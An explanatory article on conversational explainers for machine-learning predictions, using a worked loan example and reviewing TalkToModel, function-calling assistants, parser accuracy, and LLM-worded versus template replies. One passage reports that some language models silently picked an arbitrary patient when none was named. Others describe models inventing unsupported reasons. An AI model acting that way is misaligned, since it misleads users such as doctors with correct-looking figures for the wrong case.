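# Conversational interfaces for explaining machine-learning predictions: defaults, follow-up questions and user control

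## What is a conversational explanation interface, and why build one?

A conversational explanation interface, or conversational explainer, is software that answers a person's questions and follow-up questions about a predictive model in ordinary language. The model is a separate program that takes in facts about a case, such as a loan application or a set of test results, and returns a prediction, for example whether the applicant will repay or whether the patient has a disease. Developers usually fit such models to past cases by machine learning, and the result is often too complex for anyone to see why it made a particular prediction. Researchers have therefore developed methods that probe a finished model from outside to find what its predictions depend on. Users have mostly seen the output of these methods in static charts or dashboards. A conversational explainer lets them use the same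 methods through a dialogue of several turns.

### One refusal, several explanations

An invented lender is enough to show what the methods do. It scores applicants by the formula

score = 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt + 0.05 × years in job

with income and debt in thousands, and it approves a loan at a score of 0.8 or more. Ana has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 2 years in her job. Her score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the lender refuses her. Nobody needs special software to explain a formula this short. That is its advantage as an example, since a reader can check every explanation of it by hand.

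A *feature attribution* explains why Ana scored so low by giving each input feature (income, debt, years in job) a number for its share in the prediction. These numbers depend on what Ana is compared with. If the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 4 years in the job, and so scores 0.9, Ana falls 0.3 short. Her income, ten thousand below average, accounts for 0.2 of the gap, and her two fewer years in the job account for 0.1. Her debt accounts for nothing because it is exactly average. SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on game theory, produces the same figures for a formula that only adds up its terms, if it treats the features as independent. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

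A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Ana would have reached 0.8 with an income of 50, or with a debt of about 3.3, or with 6 years in her job. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a thousand of income against a year of work, so software that searches for counterfactuals has to include some such weighting.

In a *what-if query*, the user proposes the change and the model only recomputes the prediction. If Ana halved her debt to 5, she would score 0.75, and the lender would still refuse her. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational explainer for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use, and its sample questions include both counterfactuals and what-if queries. An engineer who asks what would move a forecast from high consumption to low wants a counterfactual,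 while one who asks what happens if the indoor temperature rises by five degrees is making a what-if query.

A *response curve* (technically, an individual conditional expectation or ICE curve) extends the what-if query to every value of one feature. It plots how the prediction for a single case changes as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. For Ana's income, the curve is a straight line that rises 0.02 per thousand and crosses 0.8 at 50. In a model learned from data, the curve may bend or jump, which you could not see from a single what-if query.

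All of these are *local* explanations, which means they explain one prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's attributions across all applicants. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, if debts vary widely between applicants, debt may rank first globally even though it played no part in Ana's shortfall from the average.

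### What a dashboard requires of its user

The usual way to offer several explanations together is an explanation dashboard, a point-and-click screen that arranges the methods in tabs or panels. The documentation page explainerdashboard's *ExplainerTabs* lists the seven tabs that this open-source package shows by default: feature importances, model summary, individual predictions, what-if, SHAP dependence, SHAP interactions and decision trees. A loan officer who wants to know why the lender refused Ana must recognise that the question needs a local attribution, then guess that it is on the individual predictions tab and not the feature importances tab, which shows averages over everyone. Ana herself would ask what she should change, but no tab is named after that question. To answer it, the officer has to think of trying values on the what-if tab until the prediction flips.

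Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, identify this mapping from question to view as the main burden that dashboards place on people without machine-learning training. It led to errors in their own small experiment, in which five people with healthcare backgrounds used explainerdashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. When asked which feature contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient, all five named the feature that ranked highest for patients in general. Two of them said they could not tell which ranking the question meant. When the same people put the equivalent question about a different patient to a conversational explainer, four answered correctly. Five participants are too few to establish how common the mistake is, and the researchers had discarded another five submissions in quality control.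 But the cause is easy to see, since the dashboard placed the global and local views in adjacent panels.

In a dialogue, the user types a question, and the system, rather than the user, picks the method and works out which case it applies to. The system still uses a toolkit much like the dashboard's, but the user doesn't need to know that the tools exist. The system in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for example, has twelve functions, including separate ones for a local attribution, an attribution over a whole group, a response curve, a counterfactual and a what-if prediction. Others pick out a subgroup or fetch the cases most similar to a given one.

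A conversational interface lacks one advantage of a dashboard, which shows many views at once and so lets a user come across a useful one without thinking to ask for it. Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of the participants after the experiment, and all three wanted a tool that combined a dashboard with conversation.

### A conversation about Ana

Suppose a loan officer types "Why did we refuse Ana?" into a conversational explainer. The system replies that she scored 0.6 against a threshold of 0.8, and that, relative to the average applicant, her income lowered her score by 0.2 and her short time in the job lowered it by 0.1. The officer had not specified an explanation method or a comparison with the average applicant, so the system chose both. A *default* is what a system shows or assumes when the user has not specified it. A different default, such as a counterfactual, would also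 have been a fair reply to the same question.

The officer then asks, "What if it were 45?" Here "it" could mean income or years in the job. The system has to infer that the officer means income, that the question is still about Ana, and that her debt and years in the job stay the same. It can then rerun the model and report a score of 0.7, which is still a refusal. To interpret such follow-ups, the system keeps a *dialogue state*, a record of the case, group, method and settings that the conversation is currently about.

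To see more than one value, the officer types, "Show me the whole range." The system draws the response curve for Ana's income, which crosses the threshold at 50. This is a *drill-down*, a move from a summary to more detail, a narrower group or a single case.

Finally the officer writes, "Compare her with the people we approved." This request changes an *explanation setting*, a choice that affects how the system computes or presents an explanation. Suppose approved applicants average an income of 55, a debt of 5 and 6 years in the job, which gives a score of 1.25. Ana's score is 0.65 lower. Income accounts for 0.3 of that gap, years in the job for 0.2 and debt for 0.15. Her debt, which contributed nothing in the first answer, now counts against her, although neither Ana nor the formula has changed.

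Designers of such a system therefore have to decide what answer to give first, how to interpret follow-up questions, how users can get more detail, and which settings they can change. Each decision affects what the loan officer believes about the same refusal.

### From expert systems to language models

People could question a program about its reasoning long before machine learning became the usual way to build one. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, used if-then rules supplied by medical experts. Whenever it asked the doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY. In a session printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the program asks whether a patient picked up an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule that needs this fact and lists the conditions already established separately from the one still open.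 A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that needs the first rule's conclusion. HOW, followed by the number of a condition, moves down and shows where an established fact came from. For one condition, the whole reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried for each. It showed the user the same rules it was using, so its explanations were faithful to the program almost by construction. A model learned from data usually contains no readable rules, so SHAP and similar methods have to reconstruct its behaviour from outside, and the accuracy of that reconstruction has to be checked separately.

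By the late 1980s researchers were dissatisfied with explanations that ended after one reply. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, objected that the expert systems of the time could not clarify an explanation the user had misunderstood or answer a follow-up question in context. In 1993 Moore and Paris, in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, based their solution on recordings of real conversations between teaching assistants and first-year computing students. In one, a teacher explains that the programming language C is "call-by-value" and gives a general definition. The student asks, "What's call-by-value?" Knowing that her first definition failed, the teacher works through an example with actual numbers instead of repeating it.

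Moore and Paris argued that software can do the same only if it keeps a record of the effect each part of a reply was meant to have on the listener, as well as a transcript of the reply itself. Without that record, the system can't find the part that went wrong, so at best it can start the whole explanation over in a different way. Their text planner stored these intentions along with the words.

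Cawsey's *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991) describes a system that planned the content of an explanation separately from managing the dialogue, so that a user could interrupt with a question and the system could then resume where it had stopped. A later version, EDGE, explained electronic circuits. It made an initial guess at what users knew from their stated expertise, revised the guess as they responded, and replanned when an explanation failed. However, Carberry, reviewing Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*, noted that users worked through menus and had limited scope to direct the explanation themselves.

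These planners followed their authors' analysis of what a good explainer does. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) tried to derive the pattern from data instead. They coded 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer threads and US Supreme Court hearings. In the resulting model, a dialogue can repeat the cycle of question and explanation several times on one topic, and the listener can turn it into an argument at any point after an explanation. People tended to give background with their questions when talking to other people, but almost never did so with chatbots. A designer can draw only limited conclusions from this material, because the dialogues came from only 20 transcripts, and Supreme Court hearings and Reddit threads are quite different from a loan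 officer asking about a score.

Direct testimony from people who use explanations of predictive models came in 2022. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 practitioners, 14 of them doctors who also did research and 12 of them policy researchers. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and typically looked at the five to eight features with the most weight. Of the 26, 24 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did, and 25 wanted it. When the talk turned to what such a dialogue should do, their agreement was uneven:

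| Wish | Practitioners who agreed, of 26 |
|---|---|
| No need to learn or write commands | 24 |
| A statement of how accurate the explanation is | 24 |
| Memory for context, so that follow-ups work | 23 |
| Answers in real time | 21 |
| The system chooses which explanation to run | 17 |

The interviewees were describing a tool they did not have, so the figures measure demand but not whether a dialogue would improve anyone's understanding. The wish for a statement of accuracy is as common as any other, but conversation alone cannot satisfy it, because a wrong attribution is still wrong when explained fluently. About a third of these experienced users did not express a wish to leave the choice of explanation to the system.

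The field that grew up around this demand was small at first. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, began with 1,339 publications and found 15 that met their criteria for a study of dialogue-based explanation. Twelve of the systems answered questions about why a model had made a prediction, and only four addressed how the model worked overall. The systems mostly filled in text templates, and none composed its answers freely. Only one study measured whether explanations in dialogue improved task performance, and it found no significant gain. The literature search dates from February 2023, before most of the work with large language models.

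Those models removed much of the work of getting a computer to interpret the question. TalkToModel, an influential earlier system, needed a language model specially trained to translate questions into commands with a fixed grammar. With function calling, a developer gives a general-purpose language model descriptions of predefined functions, and the model returns the name of a suitable function and its arguments in a fixed format. Krjutškov and colleagues moved their assistant from electricity forecasts to heart disease by rewriting the function descriptions, without retraining the language model.

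Language models also introduced a new problem, because they can write a persuasive reason that isn't based on any computation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, illustrate this with a man who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The reply cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant constructed the reason afterwards. A conversational explainer for Ana's lender has the same problem if the language model composes the reason itself. It avoids the problem to the extent that the figures in its answer come from running the scoring model and the language model only works out what the loan officer wants to know.

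## How does a typed question become a computed answer?

Suppose Ana is applicant 17 in the lender's files and the loan officer types, "What were the two main reasons we refused applicant 17?" A conversational explainer first has to translate this question into an operation that a program can run. Ordinary software then runs the operation and, comparing Ana with the average applicant, returns −0.2 for income, −0.1 for years in job and 0 for debt. Finally, the explainer has to translate these numbers into a reply.

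Either translation can fail. The system may misread the question and, for example, find the two features that matter most across all applicants, which for this lender could include debt. It may compute the right numbers but describe them wrongly, for example by telling the officer that Ana's income cut her chance of approval by 20 percentage points, when 0.2 is a difference in score, not a probability. Or a language model may invent a reason, such as "Her debt was unusually high", when Ana's debt is exactly average.

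A system can limit misreadings by accepting only questions from a fixed list. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, replaced the feature names in a user's question with placeholders and trained a classifier to match the rest to a reference question, such as "What are the top features it uses?" The reference question determined which explanation method to run and which answer template to fill. If the best match had a probability below 0.5, the system asked the user to rephrase. This design can't handle kinds of questions that aren't on the list, and people can combine groups, features and hypothetical changes in far more ways than anyone can list.

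### A query language: TalkToModel

TalkToModel translates the question into a small query language whose operations can be combined (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). The officer's question would become something like `filter id 17 and topk 2`. The first operation selects Ana and the second returns the two most important features. If the filter were `filter income greater than 50` instead, `topk 2` would return the two most important features for everyone in that income group. Other operations change a feature's value, search for counterfactuals or summarise the model's mistakes.

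A grammar defines which operations exist, which arguments they take and how they can be combined. Slack and colleagues checked the grammar against 31 standard questions from a published question bank and found that it could express 30. This result does not show whether the system finds the right query for a given sentence.

The developers fine-tune a language model called T5 for each dataset to translate questions into queries. They wrote 687 templates, each of which pairs a question with its query and leaves blanks for feature names and values. Software fills the blanks from the user's dataset, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs without the need to collect real questions.

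The system then uses *guided decoding* to keep the output inside the grammar. A language model writes piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability. TalkToModel sets that probability to zero for any piece the grammar forbids at that point. For the lender, the only valid feature names would be income, debt and years in job, and their only valid values would be numbers the user had typed. Every query is therefore grammatical, but it may still be the wrong one. For example, `topk 2` without the filter ranks the features for all applicants instead of for Ana.

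Once the system has a query, it runs the operations, choosing the attribution method itself unless the user names one. It then inserts the results into prewritten sentences, which usually restate the group in question with an opening such as "For the model's predictions on data with age greater than 30.0". Users who read that opening may notice if the system has answered about the wrong group.

### A list of functions: the Explainability Assistant

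Function calling requires neither the special language nor the fine-tuning. The Explainability Assistant of Krjutškov and colleagues sends a general-purpose language model the user's question, the conversation so far and a list of about twenty functions. For the officer's question, the language model might return `feature_importance(applicant_id=17)`. It must also write a sentence describing what it will do, such as "I will find out which features most influenced the decision on applicant 17." The Assistant's own server runs the function, and the user sees the sentence, the call and the result.

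The September 2026 description leaves open the option of sending summarised results back to the language model. Barbu and colleagues removed that option in the heart-disease version of October 2026. In that version, the language model writes its call and its sentence before the server computes anything, and it never receives the result. Fixed templates display the numbers.

This design was meant to protect privacy. Patient records and attributions stay on the server, and the outside company that runs the language model receives only the user's questions, the earlier function calls and the function list. However, a doctor who types a patient's details into a question still sends those details to the company. Keeping the numbers on the server also prevents the language model from misquoting them.

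This approach has two drawbacks. The language model can't use an odd result to detect that it called the wrong function, and it can't fit the reply to the question. If the officer asks for two reasons and the function returns all three of Ana's attributions, the officer gets a table of three. One of the people Barbu and colleagues interviewed had noticed that the assistant tended to produce a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. Another participant, asked to describe the model behind the predictions, named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was the language model running the conversation. The predictions came from a decision tree, which users never saw directly.

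### How accurately do systems read a request?

The usual measure is *exact match*, which counts a reading as correct only if it is identical to the query researchers assigned to the question. Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paid crowd workers to reword them, and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. The best version of T5 matched 63.5% of the questions about German credit applicants, 66.4% about criminal reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and 76.8% about diabetes.

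Scores were much higher when the training data contained the same combination of operations, at 75% to 84%, than on unfamiliar combinations, where they were 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. The test sets for unfamiliar combinations are small, and 24.1% means 7 questions out of 29. Unfamiliar combinations made up 37% of the German credit questions but 23% of the diabetes questions, so the overall scores partly reflect their share of each test set.

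In their user study on the diabetes data, Slack and colleagues counted only 6 unresolved utterances out of more than 1,000. That seems low for a parser that gets a quarter of the diabetes test questions wrong. The study's tasks may have been easier than the test questions. A misread query also still returns an answer, so it may not look like a failure.

Krjutškov and colleagues report scores of 94% and 93% for the Explainability Assistant with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they present this as an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8%, the highest of that system's three scores. The results are not directly comparable, because the Assistant's test uses different data and operations, and the researchers did not run either system on the other's questions. The Assistant's test has two sets of 100 questions, which share 20 that the researchers wrote by hand. Language models drafted the other 80 in each set, using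 the 20 as examples, and the researchers corrected them.

Much of the difference between 76% and 94% may come from the choice of language model rather than from function calling. In their own results, the same design with GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 74% to 79%, about the same as TalkToModel's best score.

*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of questions about text-processing models that covers 31 *intents*, meaning things a user might want the system to do. Barbu and colleagues built a set of 343 conversational turns to test the heart-disease version of the Assistant. Their scoring accepts different names for the same argument, so it is more lenient than a literal comparison.

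| Test | Questions | Who worded them | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues, German credit | 201 | Crowd workers, from researchers' originals | 63.5% |
| Slack and colleagues, COMPAS | 146 | Crowd workers, from researchers' originals | 66.4% |
| Slack and colleagues, diabetes | 190 | Crowd workers, from researchers' originals | 76.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, CoXQL | 112 | Researchers | 93.8% |
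| Krjutškov and colleagues, energy use | 100 (two overlapping sets) | Mostly language models, then corrected by hand | 94% and 93% |
| Barbu and colleagues, heart disease | 343 | Mostly language models, then corrected by hand | 89.8% |

None of these questions came from people who simply wanted to know something. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a version of TalkToModel for text classifiers, did test its parser on questions that study participants had typed. The parser scored higher on these (79% to 84%) than on questions the researchers had written (73%), though the interface had offered participants ready-made questions to edit.

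### Why several arguments are hard

The officer's question about two reasons closely resembles one from CoXQL, "Top 3 important features for id 3!" Wang and colleagues gave it to seven language models with three prompting strategies each, and none of the 21 attempts produced the correct query, which specifies case 3, three features and the default attribution method. When a grammar constrained the output, the models got the number right but added a method the user had not mentioned, such as LIME. With the other strategies, they mostly left the method at its default but omitted the number and requested all the features.

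Feature attribution is one of seven intents that CoXQL lists as needing multiple "slots", or arguments. The label is loose, because three of the seven take only a number, and for others "multiple" refers to the permitted values of a single choice, such as five ways to score a model. Attribution is hard because the parser has to identify the case, the number of features and the method, and it can get any of them wrong. If a parser made each of four independent choices correctly 95% of the time, it would get all four right only 81% of the time.

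The parser also has to interpret what the user leaves out. A user who names no method wants the default, and one who gives no number wants the whole list. Language models tend to add the missing details themselves. When Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword their training questions, it inserted "topk 1" into a query although the question contained no such number.

Exact match counts all these errors equally, but some matter more than others. Seeing three features instead of two takes an officer a few extra seconds, while getting LIME instead of the default may change the ranking without giving the officer any reason to suspect it.

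Checking the finished query helps a good deal. The best system on CoXQL, Llama 3 70B, chose the operation, filled in the arguments, and then compared the result with a template of what that operation accepts. It reached 93.8% with this comparison and 68.1% without it. Without the check, the best strategy seems to depend on the test. In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by the same group, the two-step approach without the check beat guided decoding for all five language models. On CoXQL, it did so for only one of seven.

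The newer models in the heart-disease test correctly handled 84% to 96% of requests that needed several functions. They had more trouble with 34 questions in which the user had left out something essential, such as which patient the question was about, and the model should have asked for it instead of carrying out the request. The two versions of Google's Gemma 4 responded correctly to these questions 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini 50%. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. A doctor could easily miss this error, because the numbers are correct for a different patient.

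Some models also tried to answer questions the system could not handle. When asked about treatment or prognosis, they ran a series of explanation functions on the patient's data instead of declining.

### Who should word the answer?

Templates keep the numbers intact but often sound stiff. In the third design, a language model writes the reply. Given Ana's attributions, it could write, "Mainly her income, which is ten thousand below average, and to a lesser extent her short time in the job." This answers the officer's question better than a table would. Without the attributions, the language model could write an equally fluent sentence about her debt, even if debt had little effect on the prediction.

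*XAgent*, a 2024 successor to an earlier system by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, is one compromise between the two. It fills a template with the computed result, then has the language model Llama 2 reword it, with instructions to improve the language without adding or omitting information. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often Llama 2 followed this instruction. If a user asks what a technical term means, Llama 2 answers from its general knowledge. The developers accept that it will sometimes be wrong because they prefer an inaccurate definition to no answer. That may be tolerable for a definition of "accuracy", but an explanation of why a loan was refused needs a stricter rule.

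Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template replies with replies generated by a language model in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025). They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had questioned a system about loan or diabetes predictions. For each exchange, they gave an OpenAI language model the prediction, the computed explanation, any earlier dialogue and the user's question, and told it to rely on nothing else. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople then rated the generated reply and the original template reply on scales from 1 to 5.

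Both groups found the generated replies more coherent, more plausible and more useful. The average rating for usefulness rose from 2.9 to 4.2 among experts and from 2.5 to 3.9 among laypeople. Their ratings of factual correctness diverged:

| Type of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
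| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge in text form | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

None of the differences among laypeople was statistically significant. Among experts, every difference was significant except the one for background knowledge, where the source was already prose and the language model only rephrased it.

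The poor result for SHAP stems from how the original system displayed attributions. It used a bar chart whose axis the designers had flipped to make it easier for laypeople. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. In Ana's case, such an error would make her low income seem to count in her favour instead of against her. The error would probably be rarer if the prompt contained signed and labelled numbers ("income: −0.2, lowered the score") instead of a description of a chart.

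The figures are shaky. The SHAP average comes from five replies and 20 expert ratings, and some participants could not see the SHAP charts, so the researchers recruited more raters. Experts also disagreed widely about which replies were correct. Even among the three who agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Feustel and colleagues tested only one language model, which they call GPT-4.1 in one passage and GPT-4o in another, and later models may make fewer such mistakes.

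The usefulness ratings are more reliable, since the raters agreed better and both groups had the same preference. Laypeople preferred the generated replies even for SHAP, where experts found the most errors. A developer who relied on laypeople's preferences to choose between templates and generated wording would therefore choose generated wording, even if it was inaccurate.

### When the explained model is a language model

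So far, the language model has only translated between the officer and a separate scoring model. People also want to ask about the predictions of models that process text, and in that case a single language model can both make the predictions and interpret the questions about them.

In InterroLang, a system by Feldhus and colleagues, the model that makes a prediction is separate from the one that explains it in plain language. The system covers three classifiers built on small language models, one of which labels tweets as offensive or not. A user can request a feature attribution over the words or word fragments of a text, which the system computes from the classifier's internals with a method called Integrated Gradients. The user can also request a *rationale*, a reason in plain language. To produce one, the system gives a different language model the tweet and the classifier's label and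 prompts it to explain the label.

The second language model has no access to the classifier's workings. Its rationales can explain why a reader might find the tweet offensive, but the classifier may have reacted to something else, such as a politician's name. Yet the ten students who tried the system rated 62.5% of the rationales as helpful, compared with 42% of the word attributions.

Feldhus and colleagues also had six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guess the classifier's label from its explanations. They were right 95% of the time with rationales and 91% with word attributions. The result is weaker evidence for rationales than it appears, because the language model already had the label when it wrote them. A rationale about insults therefore reveals the label whatever the classifier relied on.

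LLMCheckup uses a single language model to interpret the user's request, perform the task (checking a factual claim, for example), explain its own output and help compose the reply. As in InterroLang, the user can get word attributions that software computes from the model's internals, but the system gets rationales and counterfactuals by prompting the model to write them.

Wang and colleagues argue that self-explanation is crucial for faithfulness, since a second language model would give only an outsider's account. Using the same model avoids that problem, but its rationale is still separately generated text, and the reasons it gives are not necessarily the ones that produced the first answer. Wang and colleagues did not test whether they were. The travel assistant that cites a traveller's earlier remarks has the same problem, but LLMCheckup also offers computed attributions.

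Their only test of a prompted operation is a reason for caution. They asked three language models to paraphrase inputs without changing the model's answer. On commonsense questions, the answers of the two 7-billion-parameter models stayed the same only half the time, while those of the 70-billion-parameter model always did.

The researchers found that failure by running the model again on the paraphrase. Running the model on edited text can also show whether a counterfactual written by a language model changes the answer. This check doesn't work directly for a rationale, but users can approximate it in LLMCheckup, which accepts edited inputs. Someone who reads that a certain phrase determined the answer can delete the phrase and ask for a new prediction.

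## What should the system show first?

When the loan officer asked why the lender had refused Ana, the system cited her income and her short time in the job. The officer had specified only the case and the word "why". Six separate default choices determined the rest of the reply.

| Choice | In the reply about Ana | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation | Feature attribution | Counterfactual: an income of 50 would have been enough |
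| One case or the whole model | Ana's score | The features that matter most across all applicants |
| Computing method | Comparison with the average applicant | LIME, or a comparison with approved applicants |
| Number of features | Two | All three, with debt at 0 |
| Text or chart | A sentence | A bar chart |
| Amount of caveat | None, apart from naming the comparison | A warning that the figures don't tell Ana what to change |

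### Matching the explanation to the question

The first two choices usually depend on what kind of question the user has asked. The standard reference is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, the list that Slack and colleagues later used to check TalkToModel's grammar. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes how it was made. The researchers took nine kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and wrote typical questions that each could answer. They then went through the list with 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank's categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to generalise, and the remaining 24 led the researchers to add five new forms of question.

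Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a guide that pairs each type of question with suitable explanations. Applied to the lender, its main entries look like this:

| Type of question | Example | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide? | Feature importances, rules or a decision tree for the whole model |
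| Why | Why did we refuse Ana? | Her key features, a rule she fits, or similar applicants with the same outcome |
| Why not | Why didn't we approve her? | The changes she would need, or typical approved applicants |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | Features whose change would alter the outcome, or near-identical applicants who were approved |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the refusal? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same outcome |
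| What if | What if her income were 45? | The prediction after the change |

The guide also matches "how" questions to global explanations, which cover the whole model, and "why" questions to local ones, which cover a single case. It leaves almost no choice about how to answer a what-if question, but it gives three quite different ways to answer "why". In the 2020 paper, seven of the nine kinds of explanation can answer "why", although some can do so only in certain cases.

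People often ask "why?" when something has surprised them, and they mean "why not what I expected?" A designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed complained that LIME would attribute a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better. If the loan officer had expected Ana to be approved, a counterfactual would probably answer the question better than an attribution. The software can assume that the officer had approval in mind, because a loan decision has only two outcomes, but it can't determine whether the officer was comparing Ana with the average applicant or with somebody approved that morning.

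Why a user asks a question matters too. In the 2021 design process, the team asks future users what they want to know, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like. When Liao and colleagues tried this with nine doctors and research nurses, they collected 54 questions about a model that predicts events such as unplanned hospital stays. One participant wanted to ask "Why this risk?" so that she could do something about the risk. An attribution that named the patient's age would have answered her question but not helped her, because she couldn't change it. A conversational explainer that applies the guide automatically has the user's question but no interview to explain why they asked it. Liao and colleagues call the guide only a suggestion.

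A menu can avoid the ambiguity of a bare "why?" by offering only more precise questions. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which users clicked on questions such as which attributes had the biggest impact on the current prediction. That question always returned LIME's three top features. However, users of a menu have to choose between the questions themselves, which is part of the work that a conversation was supposed to remove.

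The question bank may also be incomplete. Its questions came from product designers at one company rather than from users, and when *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tried it with people using an AI system, those people repeatedly had needs it didn't cover.

An explanation that fits the user's question may still not help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a model's predictions with no explanation, feature importance scores, a single-value counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. For Ana, the two counterfactuals would be "an income of 50" and "any income of 50 or more". Only the interval version significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. This doesn't prove that intervals are better than the other two types, because the comparison was with the group that had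 no explanation. But it gives little support to the common practice of showing feature importance scores first.

### How TalkToModel chooses an attribution method

Even after a system has settled on a feature attribution for Ana, it still has to compute one. LIME and SHAP define an attribution differently and can rank the same features differently. Unless the user asks for a particular method, TalkToModel tries several and keeps the one that does best on a test of faithfulness. Slack and colleagues describe the following procedure:

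1. Compute five attributions for the case. Four come from LIME, with kernel widths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 (the kernel width determines how much weight LIME gives to points further from the case). The fifth comes from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model.
2. Take the feature that an attribution ranks first. Make 10,000 copies of the case, add a little random noise to that feature in each copy, and average the size of the change in the prediction.
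3. Do the same with noise on the top two features together, then the top three, and so on up to the top K, where K is half the number of features, rounded down. Add up the K averages.
4. Choose the attribution with the highest total. If totals differ by less than 0.01, prefer the one whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

In symbols, with f for the model and x for the case, the total is

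faithfulness = Σ (k = 1 to K) of the mean of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features)|.

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. This kind of noise can't be added to categorical features such as "owns a home", so 30% of the time TalkToModel replaces their values with ones drawn at random from the dataset. To break ties, it uses Jaccard similarity to measure how much the sets of top features overlap. This is the number of features two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, {income, debt} and {income, years in job} share one feature out of three, so their similarity is 1/3.

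The idea behind the test is that noise on an important feature should disturb the prediction more than noise on an unimportant one. Take a model with four features that computes

score = 3a + 2b + 1c + 0d.

With four features, K is 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, its average size is about 0.05 × 0.798, or 0.04, where 0.798 is the square root of 2/π. Noise on *a* alone moves the score by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 on average. Noise on *a* and *b* together moves it by √(3² + 2²) × 0.04, or about 0.144. This is less than the sum of their separate effects because independent noise in two features often partly cancels out.

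| Ranking | Noise on the top feature | Noise on the top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| *c*, then *d* | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

The correct ranking is ahead by 0.04, so no tie-breaker is needed. The test also easily rejects the ranking that starts with the two least important features.

### What the faithfulness score leaves out

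The score depends only on which features are in the top one, top two and so on, not on the size or sign of each attribution. An explanation in which Ana's low income helped her would get the same total as one in which it hurt her, provided income ranks first in both.

The score also measures sensitivity to small changes near the case, which is only one meaning of importance. The lender's formula has three features, so K is 1 and only the top feature counts. In the units used so far, adding noise of 0.05 to years in job moves Ana's score by an average of 0.0020, compared with 0.0012 for debt and 0.0008 for income. A ranking headed by years in job therefore gets the highest total, although income accounts for two thirds of the gap between Ana and the average applicant. If the lender recorded job time in months, a ranking headed by debt would get the highest total, although debt accounts for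 none of the gap. A developer can avoid this dependence on units by putting all features on a common scale, but the choice of scale also affects the ranking.

In Ana's case, all these totals are within 0.01 of each other, so TalkToModel would treat them as tied and choose by stability. Ties can also occur with models made of decision trees, whose predictions change only when an input crosses a threshold. If the noise is too small to cross a threshold, every attribution scores zero. The diabetes model in the TalkToModel user study was a gradient boosted tree, which is this kind of model.

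"Most faithful" therefore means the most faithful of the five candidates at this noise level, and all five could be poor. Four of the candidates come from LIME and one from SHAP, so LIME has more chances of being selected, though nothing about the case justifies that ratio.

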